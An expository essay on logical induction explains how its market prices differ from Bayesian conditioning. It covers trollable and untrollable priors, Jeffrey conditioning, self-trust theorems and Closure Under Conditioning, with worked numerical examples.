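Orders change partly because traders gain and lose wealth. The algorithm scales down any trade that could take a trader below its budget in some surviving world. If the deductive process proves a sentence that a trader has bought, the trader can stake its winnings on new trades, but if the process refutes the sentence, the trader has less left to stake. Traders with a good record therefore have more influence on later prices.

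In a simple market, this amounts to Bayesian updating. Suppose two traders have 10 dollars each. One assigns a probability of 80% to every claim of a certain kind, and the other assigns 40%. Each divides all its money between shares of the claim and shares of its negation, in proportion to its probabilities. Together they put 12 of their 20 dollars on the claim, so the price that balances the market is 60 cents. If the claim is true, the first trader's 8 dollars become 13.33 and the second trader's 4 dollars become 6.67. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two traders would now give them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the same ratio as their wealth. A share of the next claim of this kind will cost 66.7 cents.

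A trader in a logical inductor does not need to assign probabilities. One trader may only compare the prices of φ and "not not φ" and trade on the difference. Another may sell claims priced at about 80 cents because too few such claims have come true. These traders influence prices, but they assign no probability to any theorem, so Bayes's formula cannot be applied to them. Prices can also move without a new theorem, when a trader finishes a calculation or the algorithm adds another trader to the composite.

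The algorithm does not learn by conditioning, because it raises prices from 0 and conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. On any given day, it prices infinitely many theorems at 0, and the price of each one later tends to 1.

The algorithm can raise a price from 0 because the rule it uses to search for prices adds to the current price the number of shares the composite trader would buy, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the composite trader would buy 0.3 of a share of φ at a price of 0, the rule moves the price to 0.3. So 0 can be the final price only if the composite trader would not buy φ at that price.

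### Conditioning a weaker prior on proofs

Perhaps a different prior could still learn from theorems by conditioning, but it would have to give some theorems a probability below 1. A natural candidate is a computable prior that is coherent only with respect to "and", "or" and "not". Such a prior assigns probability 1 to "φ or not φ", but it may give a theorem with a long proof a probability of 30%, which conditioning raises to 1 once the theorem is proved.

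*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows that a reasoner who conditions on a fixed prior can be manipulated by a "troll", someone who reveals only true theorems but chooses their order. If the prior is computable, obeys the laws for "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem of PA probability 0, then the troll can drive the probability of any sentence x that has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 as low or as high as they like.

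The troll lowers the probability of x by revealing a consequence of x that is unlikely under the prior. Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that form two balls, each the size of the original, and people who learn this may become less confident in the axiom.

The proof needs a theorem y whose probability given x is at most 1/2. Demski obtains one from the fact that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the sentences it refutes. We can also construct one directly. Gödel's methods produce a sentence y that PA proves equivalent to "the probability of y given x is at most 1/2". PA can verify the program's calculation of this probability. If the result is at most 1/2, PA proves y, so y is the theorem we need. If the result is more than 1/2, PA refutes y, so "not y" is a theorem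 with a probability below 1/2 given x, and we can use it instead. (If the program only approximates its probabilities, the bound is slightly above 1/2.)

The troll now reveals "x implies y", which is a theorem because y is. Suppose the prior gave 20% to "x and y", 30% to "x and not y", and 50% to "not x". The new theorem eliminates the 30% and leaves everything else, so the probability of x falls from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%. In general,

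new odds of x = old odds of x × P(y given x),

so the odds at least halve. The updated probabilities still satisfy the assumptions of the theorem, so the troll can find another suitable y and repeat the trick. If x starts at 50%, ten repetitions bring it below 0.1%.

To raise the probability of x, the troll applies the same trick to "not x". It finds a theorem z whose probability given "not x" is at most 1/2 and reveals "not x implies z", which at least doubles the odds of x. After enough such theorems, the probability of x is above 99.9%, and the troll can lower it again. Demski credits this proof mainly to Garrabrant.

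The swings can continue as long as no single step moves the probability of x to 0 or 1. If x is independent of PA, this never happens with a prior that gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. PA then does not refute "x and y", so x always keeps some probability.

The main theorem of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that the troll can also manipulate a reasoner who conditions on "θ is provable" instead of on θ itself, and who accepts that whatever is provable is true. The requirements on x are slightly different in this case. Demski had proposed this kind of update because a reasoner's earlier self would approve of it.

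The troll can mislead the reasoner even about a sentence that PA will eventually prove or refute, right up until the proof arrives. The problem therefore isn't limited to undecidable sentences, where the reasoner's beliefs may not seem to matter much. Demski worries more that a reasoner could mislead itself, without a troll, by looking for proofs in a bad order.

A troll cannot do this to a logical inductor. If the troll is a program, the theorems it reveals form a deductive process, even if it chooses them in response to the market's prices. The algorithm meets the logical induction criterion for every deductive process, so the price of x converges.

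### A prior that cannot be trolled

Someone who sees a hundred red balls from a large pit should draw different conclusions if the balls were sampled at random than if somebody picked out the red ones. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* reports a suggestion that the troll's victim mistakenly ignores this kind of difference by conditioning on a theorem without asking why it was revealed. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that takes this into account, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

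The construction starts from Demski's 2012 random theory, with a weaker test of consistency. A random process draws sentences from a distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and rejects a sentence only if it contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". As before, the probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the list. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the list as a model of the theorem prover. If the prover's seventh theorem is θ, the reasoner conditions on "the seventh sentence in the list is θ", which is more information than θ alone. A program can calculate the resulting probabilities to any desired accuracy.

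A troll cannot push these probabilities to extremes. Until the announced theorems settle a sentence x, the process draws x next with probability at least μ(x), and "not x" with probability at least μ(not x). The probability of x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) is 1/1,000 and μ(not x) is 1/2,000, the troll cannot push the probability of x below 0.1% or above 99.95%.

The probabilities also converge. A reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives a simple version of the argument. If μ(x) is again 1/1,000, we can choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and has all but 1/100,000 of the total probability under μ. As we keep drawing from μ, there is about a 99% chance that we draw x before anything outside this set. By the time we draw x, the process has either accepted it or rejected it as inconsistent with the list. So sentences outside the set affect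 the probability of x by at most about 1%.

There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in the set true or false, so the announced theorems can rule out new labelings only finitely many times. After the last labeling is ruled out, the probability of x can move by at most about 1%. A larger set gives a smaller margin, so the probability converges. The limit depends on which sentences the prover eventually announces, not on their order. If the prover announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

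So a Bayesian can learn from theorems by conditioning and still converge. But Eisenstat's prior assigns probability 1 to the announcements eventually settling every sentence. A prover that announces only theorems of PA will never settle Con(PA), so the prior assigns probability 0 to the kind of sequence the Bayesian receives.

The prior also learns little from patterns. Earlier announcements affect later draws only by ruling sentences out. Suppose the prover has announced a million theorems of the form "on input k, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The random process is still no more likely to draw the next such claim, relative to its negation, than it was at the start. So the convergence proof gives nothing like provability induction, which would make a logical inductor's price for the next claim tend to 1. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a later version of the post,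 similarly complains that one argument by induction can settle infinitely many sentences that are essentially the same, and that it seems unnatural to single out finitely many of them. Any μ must do this because its probabilities add up to 1.

### Could the limit serve as the prior?

We could instead start with P_∞, the probabilities that a logical inductor reaches in the limit. P_∞ is coherent, so conditioning it on theorems leaves it unchanged, and the market's prices would be the same every day. No program can compute these prices, so this does not meet the formal definition of a market. Even if we ignore that, *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018) shows that an efficient trader could exploit it.

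The theory leaves the bits b1, b2, b3, … completely free. At level m, there are 2^m sentences of the form "the first m bits are …", and exactly one of them is true. If the prices are coherent, they add up to 1 dollar, so at least one sentence costs at most 2^(−m) dollars. The trader goes through all the sentences, level by level, one a day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends 1 dollar on the next sentence. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and can never lose more than 1 dollar.

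| Level | Sentences | Price of the cheapest, at most | Shares for 1 dollar, at least | Net worth if it is true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0.50 | 2 | $1 |
| 3 | 8 | $0.125 | 8 | $7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about $0.001 | 1,024 | $1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about $0.000001 | 1,048,576 | $1,048,575 |

Because the theory leaves the bits undetermined, the lowest-priced sentence at each level is true in some world consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader's plausible gains therefore have no upper bound, and it exploits the market.

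The same trader cannot exploit a logical inductor, whose prices only approach P_∞. The trader can still buy cheap sentences from the logical inductor, so its plausible gains are again unlimited. Since this does not amount to exploitation, the trader must also lose money on resale, and these losses must add up without limit. The movement of prices towards P_∞ is therefore part of what protects a logical inductor, and a market that started at P_∞ would lack that protection.

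The post also tries to build the tree in PA itself by translating strings of bits into consistency statements. A comment points out that some of these strings are impossible. For example, PA + Con(PA) cannot be consistent if PA is inconsistent. The comment suggests using self-referential sentences instead, chosen so that both answers remain possible at every branch. The flawed tree still allows unlimited gains across different worlds. If the bits state whether PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on are consistent, m + 1 strings remain possible at level m, and one of them costs at most 1/(m + 1) dollars. But with the corrected tree, the gains can be unlimited in a single world, because at every branch one continuation costs at most half as much as the string before it, and we can follow the cheaper continuation forever.

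*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* takes the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and proposes two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation:

- The worlds in which the trader's gains are unlimited must have a positive total probability.
- In some world, the trader's net worth must tend to infinity and not just reach higher and higher peaks.

The first proposal would exclude gains in a single world of probability 0, such as the one in which the price halves at every branch. If a program could list the bits of that world, Uniform Non-Dogmatism would keep the prices above some positive number, so no program can. The second proposal would exclude the trader in the table, because in any given world it is usually down 1 dollar and only occasionally far ahead.

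According to the same comment, the second proposal still rules out every constant distribution. The argument uses a trader that looks for sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(−n) dollars. It spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth conjunction, which buys at least one share, and keeps what it buys. The trader spends at most 1 dollar in total, but in a world where all the φ_n are true it owns more and more shares worth a dollar each, so its net worth tends to infinity. Its trades must depend continuously on prices, so it cannot just check whether a price is below 2^(−n). Instead it uses sharper and sharper tests, and if a conjunction proves too expensive, it sells that conjunction and all later ones for what it paid and tries another sentence.

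The first proposal does not seem to be enough either, at least if we measure the worlds by P_∞ itself. The trader in the table buys every string at every level, so in each world it eventually buys the correct string at each level. Its gains are unlimited in every world where the price of the correct string tends to 0. The price can stay above a positive number for only countably many bit sequences, which fair coin tosses would produce with probability 0. P_∞ dominates the universal semimeasure, which dominates the fair-coin distribution, so P_∞ gives positive total probability to the worlds where the trader's gains are unlimited.

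Together, however, the two proposals would allow P_∞ to be a constant market. If prices are constant and coherent, every trade has an expected value of 0 according to those prices, so the trader's expected net worth is always 0. Suppose the trader never risks more than 1 dollar, but its net worth tends to infinity with a probability of 1%. Then on some day it would be more than 1,000 dollars ahead with a probability of at least 0.5%. Those gains would add at least 5 dollars to its expected net worth, and its possible losses would subtract at most 1 dollar, so its expected net worth would be at least 4 dollars, which contradicts the value of 0.

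### Rational change without conditioning

Long before logical induction, Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational person can change their mind without conditioning on anything. He states in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that conditioning on E is the right way to get from old probabilities to new ones exactly when the person is now certain of E and the probability of every other proposition given E is the same as before.

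Bayesian conditioning on θ would raise the probability of θ to 1 and leave the probability of φ given θ unchanged. A logical inductor may do neither on the day a proof of θ appears. The price of θ may still be below 1 dollar, and traders may have discovered a connection between θ and φ that changes the probability of φ given θ.

Jeffrey also described a less restrictive kind of update, now called Jeffrey conditioning. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, it applies when the probabilities given E stay the same but the person does not become certain of E. If the probability of E changes to q, the new probability of H is

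q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not E).

For example, a quick test may leave someone 95% sure that a large number is prime. If another claim is 80% likely if the number is prime and 10% likely if it is not, the claim's new probability is 76.5%. Jeffrey conditioning is also called probability kinematics. A review of Jeffrey's last book, *Subjective Probability*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes learning in this theory as an event that changes a person's probabilities, not necessarily by explicit conditioning on a proposition.

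Jeffrey did not think that every rational change of belief had to take this form either. His wider view, which he calls radical probabilism in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, rejects the idea that people may change their beliefs only by learning certainties, so it leaves room for changes that come from thinking for longer. Logical inductors can also make changes that Jeffrey conditioning does not allow, such as raising the probability of H from 0.

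The classical argument for conditioning is another Dutch book. Suppose someone gives E a probability of 50% and H given E a probability of 60%, but will lower the probability of H to 50% after learning E. A bookmaker sells this person a 60-cent bet that pays 1 dollar if E and H are both true and is refunded if E is false. If E is true, the bookmaker buys the bet back for 50 cents and gains 10 cents. The bookmaker also bets this person 5 cents at even odds that E is false, and so ends up 5 cents ahead whether E is true or false.

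But the bookmaker has to know in advance that the person's probability will fall. If it might instead rise to 70%, the bookmaker could lose money by selling the bet. An efficient trader usually cannot predict the prices set by the 2016 algorithm, because the algorithm takes far longer to run than the trader does. A logical inductor can therefore depart from conditioning as long as no efficient trader can predict how it will depart.

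### Expecting no net change

For a Bayesian, today's probability of a claim is always the average of its possible values after the next observation, weighted by how likely each value is. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery. A reasoner who expects to see evidence tomorrow that will convince them that Miss Scarlet is guilty must already believe it today. If there is a 30% chance of evidence that would raise the probability of guilt to 90%, and the probability will otherwise fall to 20%, then today's probability must be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%.

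A logical inductor has a similar property, but stating it requires a definition of what the inductor expects its own future price to be. The market is computable, so we can describe its price on any later day in the language of PA, although calculating that price may take a long time. Let X be such a quantity, with a value between 0 and 1. The market's expectation of X on day n, written E_n(X), is the average of its prices for the n claims "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n". If these claims cost 100, 80, 50 and 10 cents on day 4, the expectation of X is 0.60. The more obvious definition, multiplying each possible range of X by its price and adding up the results, could give a total above 1, because a market that has not yet learned that X has only one value might give several ranges a high price.

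The theorem, called No Expected Net Update, is that for any sequence of sentences φ_n that an efficient program can write out,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("the price of φ_n on day f(n)") tends to 0 as n grows.

Here f(n) can be the next day, n + 1, or a much later day such as 2^n. If the market can predict on day n that the price of φ_n will be 70 cents on day f(n), it learns to price φ_n at about 70 cents on day n.

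A trader could profit if this failed. Suppose φ_n costs 60 cents today, but the market's prices imply an expected price of 70 cents on day f(n). The trader buys a share of φ_n and sells 1/n of a share in each of the n claims about the future price, which brings in 70 cents. On day f(n), it sells φ_n at that day's price. It owes the same amount on the claims it sold, rounded up to a multiple of 1/n, so it keeps 10 cents minus at most 1/n dollars. If opportunities like this kept arising, the trader could wait for each set of trades to settle before starting the next, and make unlimited profits.

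For a Bayesian, the corresponding equation follows from the laws of probability and holds exactly at every step. For a logical inductor, it holds only approximately, for large n. It also doesn't determine how prices should change, and only rules out changes whose average direction the market could have predicted.

A more general theorem covers expectations restricted to certain cases. Suppose X_n is the value of the nth bundle of goods in a series, and we count only the cases in which the inductor will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents. Its present estimate of the bundle's value in those cases is about equal to the later estimate it expects to make.

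From this result Garrabrant and colleagues derive a theorem they call Self-Trust. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later price for φ being above p, is at least about p. The inductor thus treats its future prices as based on better information than its present ones. For example, an inductor that now gives φ 30% would give it at least about 95% conditional on the price later being above 95 cents.

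The exact theorem has to allow for paradoxical sentences. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φ_n is false, so an inductor that learns this should give φ_n a probability near 0, not 50% or more. To avoid this problem, the theorem replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p.

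A related theorem, Paradox Resistance, shows why this gradual condition is reasonable. Let φ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. As n grows, that price tends to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 50 cents it will fall on. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor would therefore give φ_n a very low probability if told that its price on day n will be exactly 50 cents, but roughly 50% if told only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

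## Which kinds of conditioning do work?

If we take a logical inductor over Γ and condition each day's prices on a sentence ψ, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem Closure Under Conditioning. It also covers conditioning on a list of sentences that grows every day. Conditioning a fixed prior on theorems, however, does not reproduce a logical inductor's daily prices.

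### Conditional prices

The conditional price of φ given ψ on day n is

P_n(φ given ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

if "φ and ψ" costs less than ψ, and 1 otherwise. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 40 cents, the conditional price of φ is 30 cents.

A coherent reasoner would not need the cap at 1, because "φ and ψ" implies ψ and so cannot be more probable than ψ, but a market may take a while to learn this. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that has not yet learned by day 17 how "and" applies to a particular φ and ψ. It prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, so without the cap the conditional probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200%.

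The definition also gives φ a conditional price of 1 when ψ has a price of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt this rule mainly for convenience, though they mention that it could be justified by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. On a day when the rule applies, φ and "not φ" both have a conditional price of 1. If Γ does not refute ψ, there are only finitely many such days, because the price of ψ tends to a positive number.

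### The theorem

Closure Under Conditioning has two parts:

- The prices P_n(φ given ψ) form a logical inductor over Γ with the extra axiom ψ.
- If an efficient program writes out ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, …, then the prices P_n(φ given ψ_1 and … and ψ_n) form a logical inductor over Γ with all the ψ_i as extra axioms.

Every theorem about logical inductors therefore applies to the conditional prices too. For example, if we condition a logical inductor over PA on "PA is inconsistent", the conditional price of "a contradiction exists" goes to 1, but the conditional price of a contradiction within any computable bound still goes to 0.

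### Translating the bets

To prove the first part, suppose that some efficient trader exploits the conditional market. We can then construct a second trader that makes equivalent bets in the original market and exploits that market, which is impossible.

Suppose again that "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 40 cents, and that the conditional trader buys a share of φ for 30 cents. The copying trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 12 cents and sells 0.3 shares of ψ, which also brings in 12 cents. The package costs nothing, and its value depends on the world:

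| World | Value of "φ and ψ" | Owed on 0.3 shares of ψ | Copying trader's gain | Conditional trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $1 | $0.30 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| ψ true, φ false | $0 | $0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| ψ false | $0 | $0 | $0 | Axiom ψ rules this world out |

The package is a bet on φ at 30 cents that is void if ψ is false. When the conditional trader sells φ instead, the copying trader sells "φ and ψ" and buys ψ, and the gains and losses change sign.

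Suppose the conditional trader is never more than 5 dollars down. The copying trader has the same net worth in worlds where ψ is true and a net worth of 0 in worlds where ψ is false, so its plausible net worth is never below −5 dollars. Its plausible net worth is also unbounded above, like the conditional trader's, because every world that is plausible in the conditional market is also plausible in the original one, where the deductive process reveals less. So the copying trader exploits the original market.

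The full proof has to deal with prices of ψ near 0, because the copying trader divides by the price of ψ and its orders must depend continuously on prices. If Γ does not refute ψ, non-dogmatism gives ψ a positive limiting price. Suppose this limit is 40 cents. Then the price is below 20 cents on only finitely many days, and changing it to 1 dollar on those days does not affect whether the market is a logical inductor. After this change, the copying trader can divide by 0.20 or the price of ψ, whichever is larger. This always gives the correct ratio, and the result varies continuously with the prices.

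The conditional trader's orders may depend on conditional prices, so the copying trader has to compute those as well. It uses 1 or the ratio, whichever is smaller. (The appendix to "Logical Induction" has "max" in this formula where it needs "min".)

The cap causes a different problem on days like day 17, when the conditional trader can buy φ for 1 dollar. An equivalent package at the original prices would contain one share of "φ and ψ" and a debt of 12 shares of ψ. It would lose 11 dollars if both sentences are true and 12 dollars if only ψ is. The copying trader therefore skips such purchases, and it misses no profit because a share that costs 1 dollar can never be worth more.

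To keep its orders continuous, the copying trader phases out its purchases as the ratio rises from 1 to slightly above 1. It overpays a little within that range, but the range is chosen to be so narrow that this costs at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and at most 1 dollar in total. Sales need no such adjustment, because when the conditional trader sells φ at the capped price of 1 dollar, the copying trader sells at the uncapped ratio, which is higher.

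### When the list of conditions grows

In the second part of the theorem, the bets that the copying trader makes on day n are void unless ψ_1, …, ψ_n are all true. In a world where the first 49 of these sentences are true and ψ_50 is false, the bets from the first 49 days count and all later bets are void, so the copying trader's net worth stays where it was on day 49. On that day the world was still plausible in the conditional market, so the conditional trader was at most 5 dollars down in it. Overpayment adds at most 1 dollar to this loss, so the copying trader is never more than 6 dollars down.

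The copying trader now divides by the price of a different sentence every day, and ordinary non-dogmatism allows these prices to tend to 0. If Γ is consistent with the whole list, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the limiting prices of all the conjunctions above a single positive number ε. For the proof to work, the price of the nth conjunction must also be high enough on day n, possibly long before it settles. The Preemptive Learning theorem ensures this. If an efficient program writes out φ_1, φ_2, …, and the price of each φ_n reaches at least ε at some point from day n onwards, then for large n the price of φ_n is already at least about ε on day n.

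The theorem requires that a program write out the conditions ψ_i, which excludes some ordinary evidence. In general, no program can generate reports of real coin tosses, so the theorem does not apply to a market that conditions on each toss as it happens. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a logical inductor could receive one random bit a day, but they leave the construction out of their paper.

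### Peano arithmetic from pure logic

Let Γ contain only the axioms of logic, in the language of arithmetic. A logical inductor over Γ has no information about what "plus" and "times" mean. But an efficient program can write out the axioms of PA, so on each day n we can condition that day's prices on the first n axioms. The result is a logical inductor over PA, by the second part of the theorem.

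The post *universal inductors* develops this idea using a market whose deductive process reveals nothing. Each day, the market's prices form a probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, so they obey the laws for "and", "or" and "not", and conditional prices need no cap. To get a logical inductor over PA, we match the bits with the basic sentences of arithmetic and condition the distribution for day n on the theorems that a deductive process for PA has revealed by then. Conditioning the same distributions on theorems of ZFC gives a logical inductor over ZFC. The post states these results without proofs.

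This does not conflict with the theorem about trolls, because that theorem is about conditioning a fixed prior. The distribution from day 100 would be such a prior. It is computable, so the universal semimeasure M dominates it, and like M it gives the completions of PA a total probability of 0. Conditioning it on more and more theorems could therefore fail in the same way as conditioning M.

A universal inductor avoids this by using a new distribution every day. These distributions converge to a limit that gives the completions of PA a positive probability.

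It is unclear how much the choice of universal inductor matters. Any two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor, but *universal inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two universal inductors do too.

### Conditioning before or after the limit

If Γ does not refute ψ, conditioning each day's prices on ψ and then taking the limit gives the same result as conditioning P_∞ on ψ. The price of "φ and ψ" converges to P_∞(φ and ψ), and the price of ψ converges to P_∞(ψ), which is positive by non-dogmatism. Their ratio therefore converges to P_∞(φ and ψ) / P_∞(ψ). The cap does not change the limit, because P_∞ is coherent and so this ratio is at most 1.

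In the earlier example, P_∞ gave Con(PA_1), the consistency statement of PA + Con(PA), a probability of 91.7% given Con(PA). If we instead condition each day's prices on Con(PA), the price of Con(PA_1) therefore tends to the same 91.7%.

Conditional prices can take much longer to settle when ψ is improbable. An error of 0.0005 in the price of "φ and ψ" changes the conditional price by less than a tenth of a percentage point if ψ has a limiting price of 0.60, but by 50 percentage points if ψ has a limiting price of 0.001.

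For a growing list of conditions, it is not enough that the price of each sentence converges. Let C_n be "ψ_1 and … and ψ_n". On day n we divide by the price of C_n, which may still be far from its own limit. But we can derive the corresponding result from Affine Coherence and uniform non-dogmatism, provided that Γ is consistent with the whole list:

1. Each C_n implies the ones before it, so P_∞(C_n) never rises as n grows. By uniform non-dogmatism it stays above some ε > 0, so it converges to a positive number L.
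2. P_∞(φ and C_n) never rises either, so it converges to some number K.
3. An efficient program can write out the sentences C_n and "φ and C_n". By Affine Coherence, their prices on day n therefore converge to the same numbers, L and K.
4. The conditional price of φ given C_n on day n therefore converges to K/L.

By countable additivity, L is the total probability of the completions that contain every ψ_i, and K is the total probability of those that also contain φ. So conditioning P_∞ on the whole infinite list at once gives K/L. In particular, if we obtain a logical inductor over PA from one over pure logic, its limit is the original P_∞ restricted to the completions of PA and scaled up so that their total probability is 1.

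The same holds for the chain of theories PA_0, PA_1, PA_2, …, where conditioning P_∞ on all the statements Con(PA_k) gave Con(PA_ω) a probability of 90%. If we condition the daily prices on one more of these statements each day, the price of Con(PA_ω) also tends to 90%.

### Same-day prices and later revisions

Closure Under Conditioning relates two sets of prices on the same day and doesn't describe how a market's prices change from one day to the next. If the price of φ given ψ is 30 cents today and the deductive process outputs ψ tomorrow, the price of φ tomorrow need not be 30 cents.

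If an efficient program writes out theorems θ_1, θ_2, θ_3, …, conditioning on θ_n on day n has little effect on prices when n is large. The price of θ_n on day n tends to 1 by provability induction, and the difference between that day's prices of "φ and θ_n" and φ tends to 0 by Affine Coherence. The price of φ given θ_n therefore approaches the ordinary price of φ. The proof of θ_n may still change prices when it appears, but the earlier conditional prices do not predict that change.

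The theorem also does not identify one correct logical inductor over the enlarged theory. We could run the 2016 algorithm from the beginning with Con(PA) among its axioms, and the resulting market would also satisfy the criterion, but it might give Con(PA_1) a limiting probability other than 91.7%.

### Conditions that the theory refutes

Mathematicians often reason from assumptions that turn out to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. The theorem was proved in 1994, so in classical logic its negation implies everything, including 1 = 2, but the 1993 answer still seems more sensible.

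A logical inductor doesn't guarantee such answers. If Γ refutes ψ, the prices of ψ and "φ and ψ" both tend to 0, but their ratio can vary almost arbitrarily. Suppose ψ costs 4 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 3 cents, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 75 cents. If the prices later fall to 0.01 cents and 0.001 cents, the conditional price drops to 10 cents, even though both original prices were already close to their correct limit of 0.

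Closure Under Conditioning still holds in this case, but only trivially. Once the deductive process refutes ψ, no world is compatible with both ψ and the theorems. After that, a trader can make no further gains that count towards exploitation, so every market is a logical inductor over the contradictory axioms, whatever its prices. In the original market, a trader has little to gain from a foolish conditional price, because any bet that depends on ψ becomes void once ψ is refuted.

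Until ψ is refuted, the market has to allow for worlds in which ψ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues think its conditional prices are likely to be reasonable during this period if the refutation takes a long time, but they have not proved this. The difficulty can also begin well before the refutation. If an efficient program writes out refutable sentences ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, …, the price of ψ_n on day n tends to 0, so for large n the price conditional on ψ_n is already a ratio of two very small numbers on that day.

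Conditioning works as long as Γ does not refute the condition, even if the condition is false. For example, conditioning on "PA is inconsistent" works because PA does not refute it, even though PA is consistent. PA does refute any false claim about what a particular halting program outputs, so conditioning on such a claim does not work.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite an argument by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein that such claims are central to designing reliable decision-making algorithms. Suppose a deterministic program chooses among three actions by estimating what would happen if it output a, b or c. It will output only one. If it outputs a, "the program outputs b" and "the program outputs c" are both refutable, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the estimates conditional on either.
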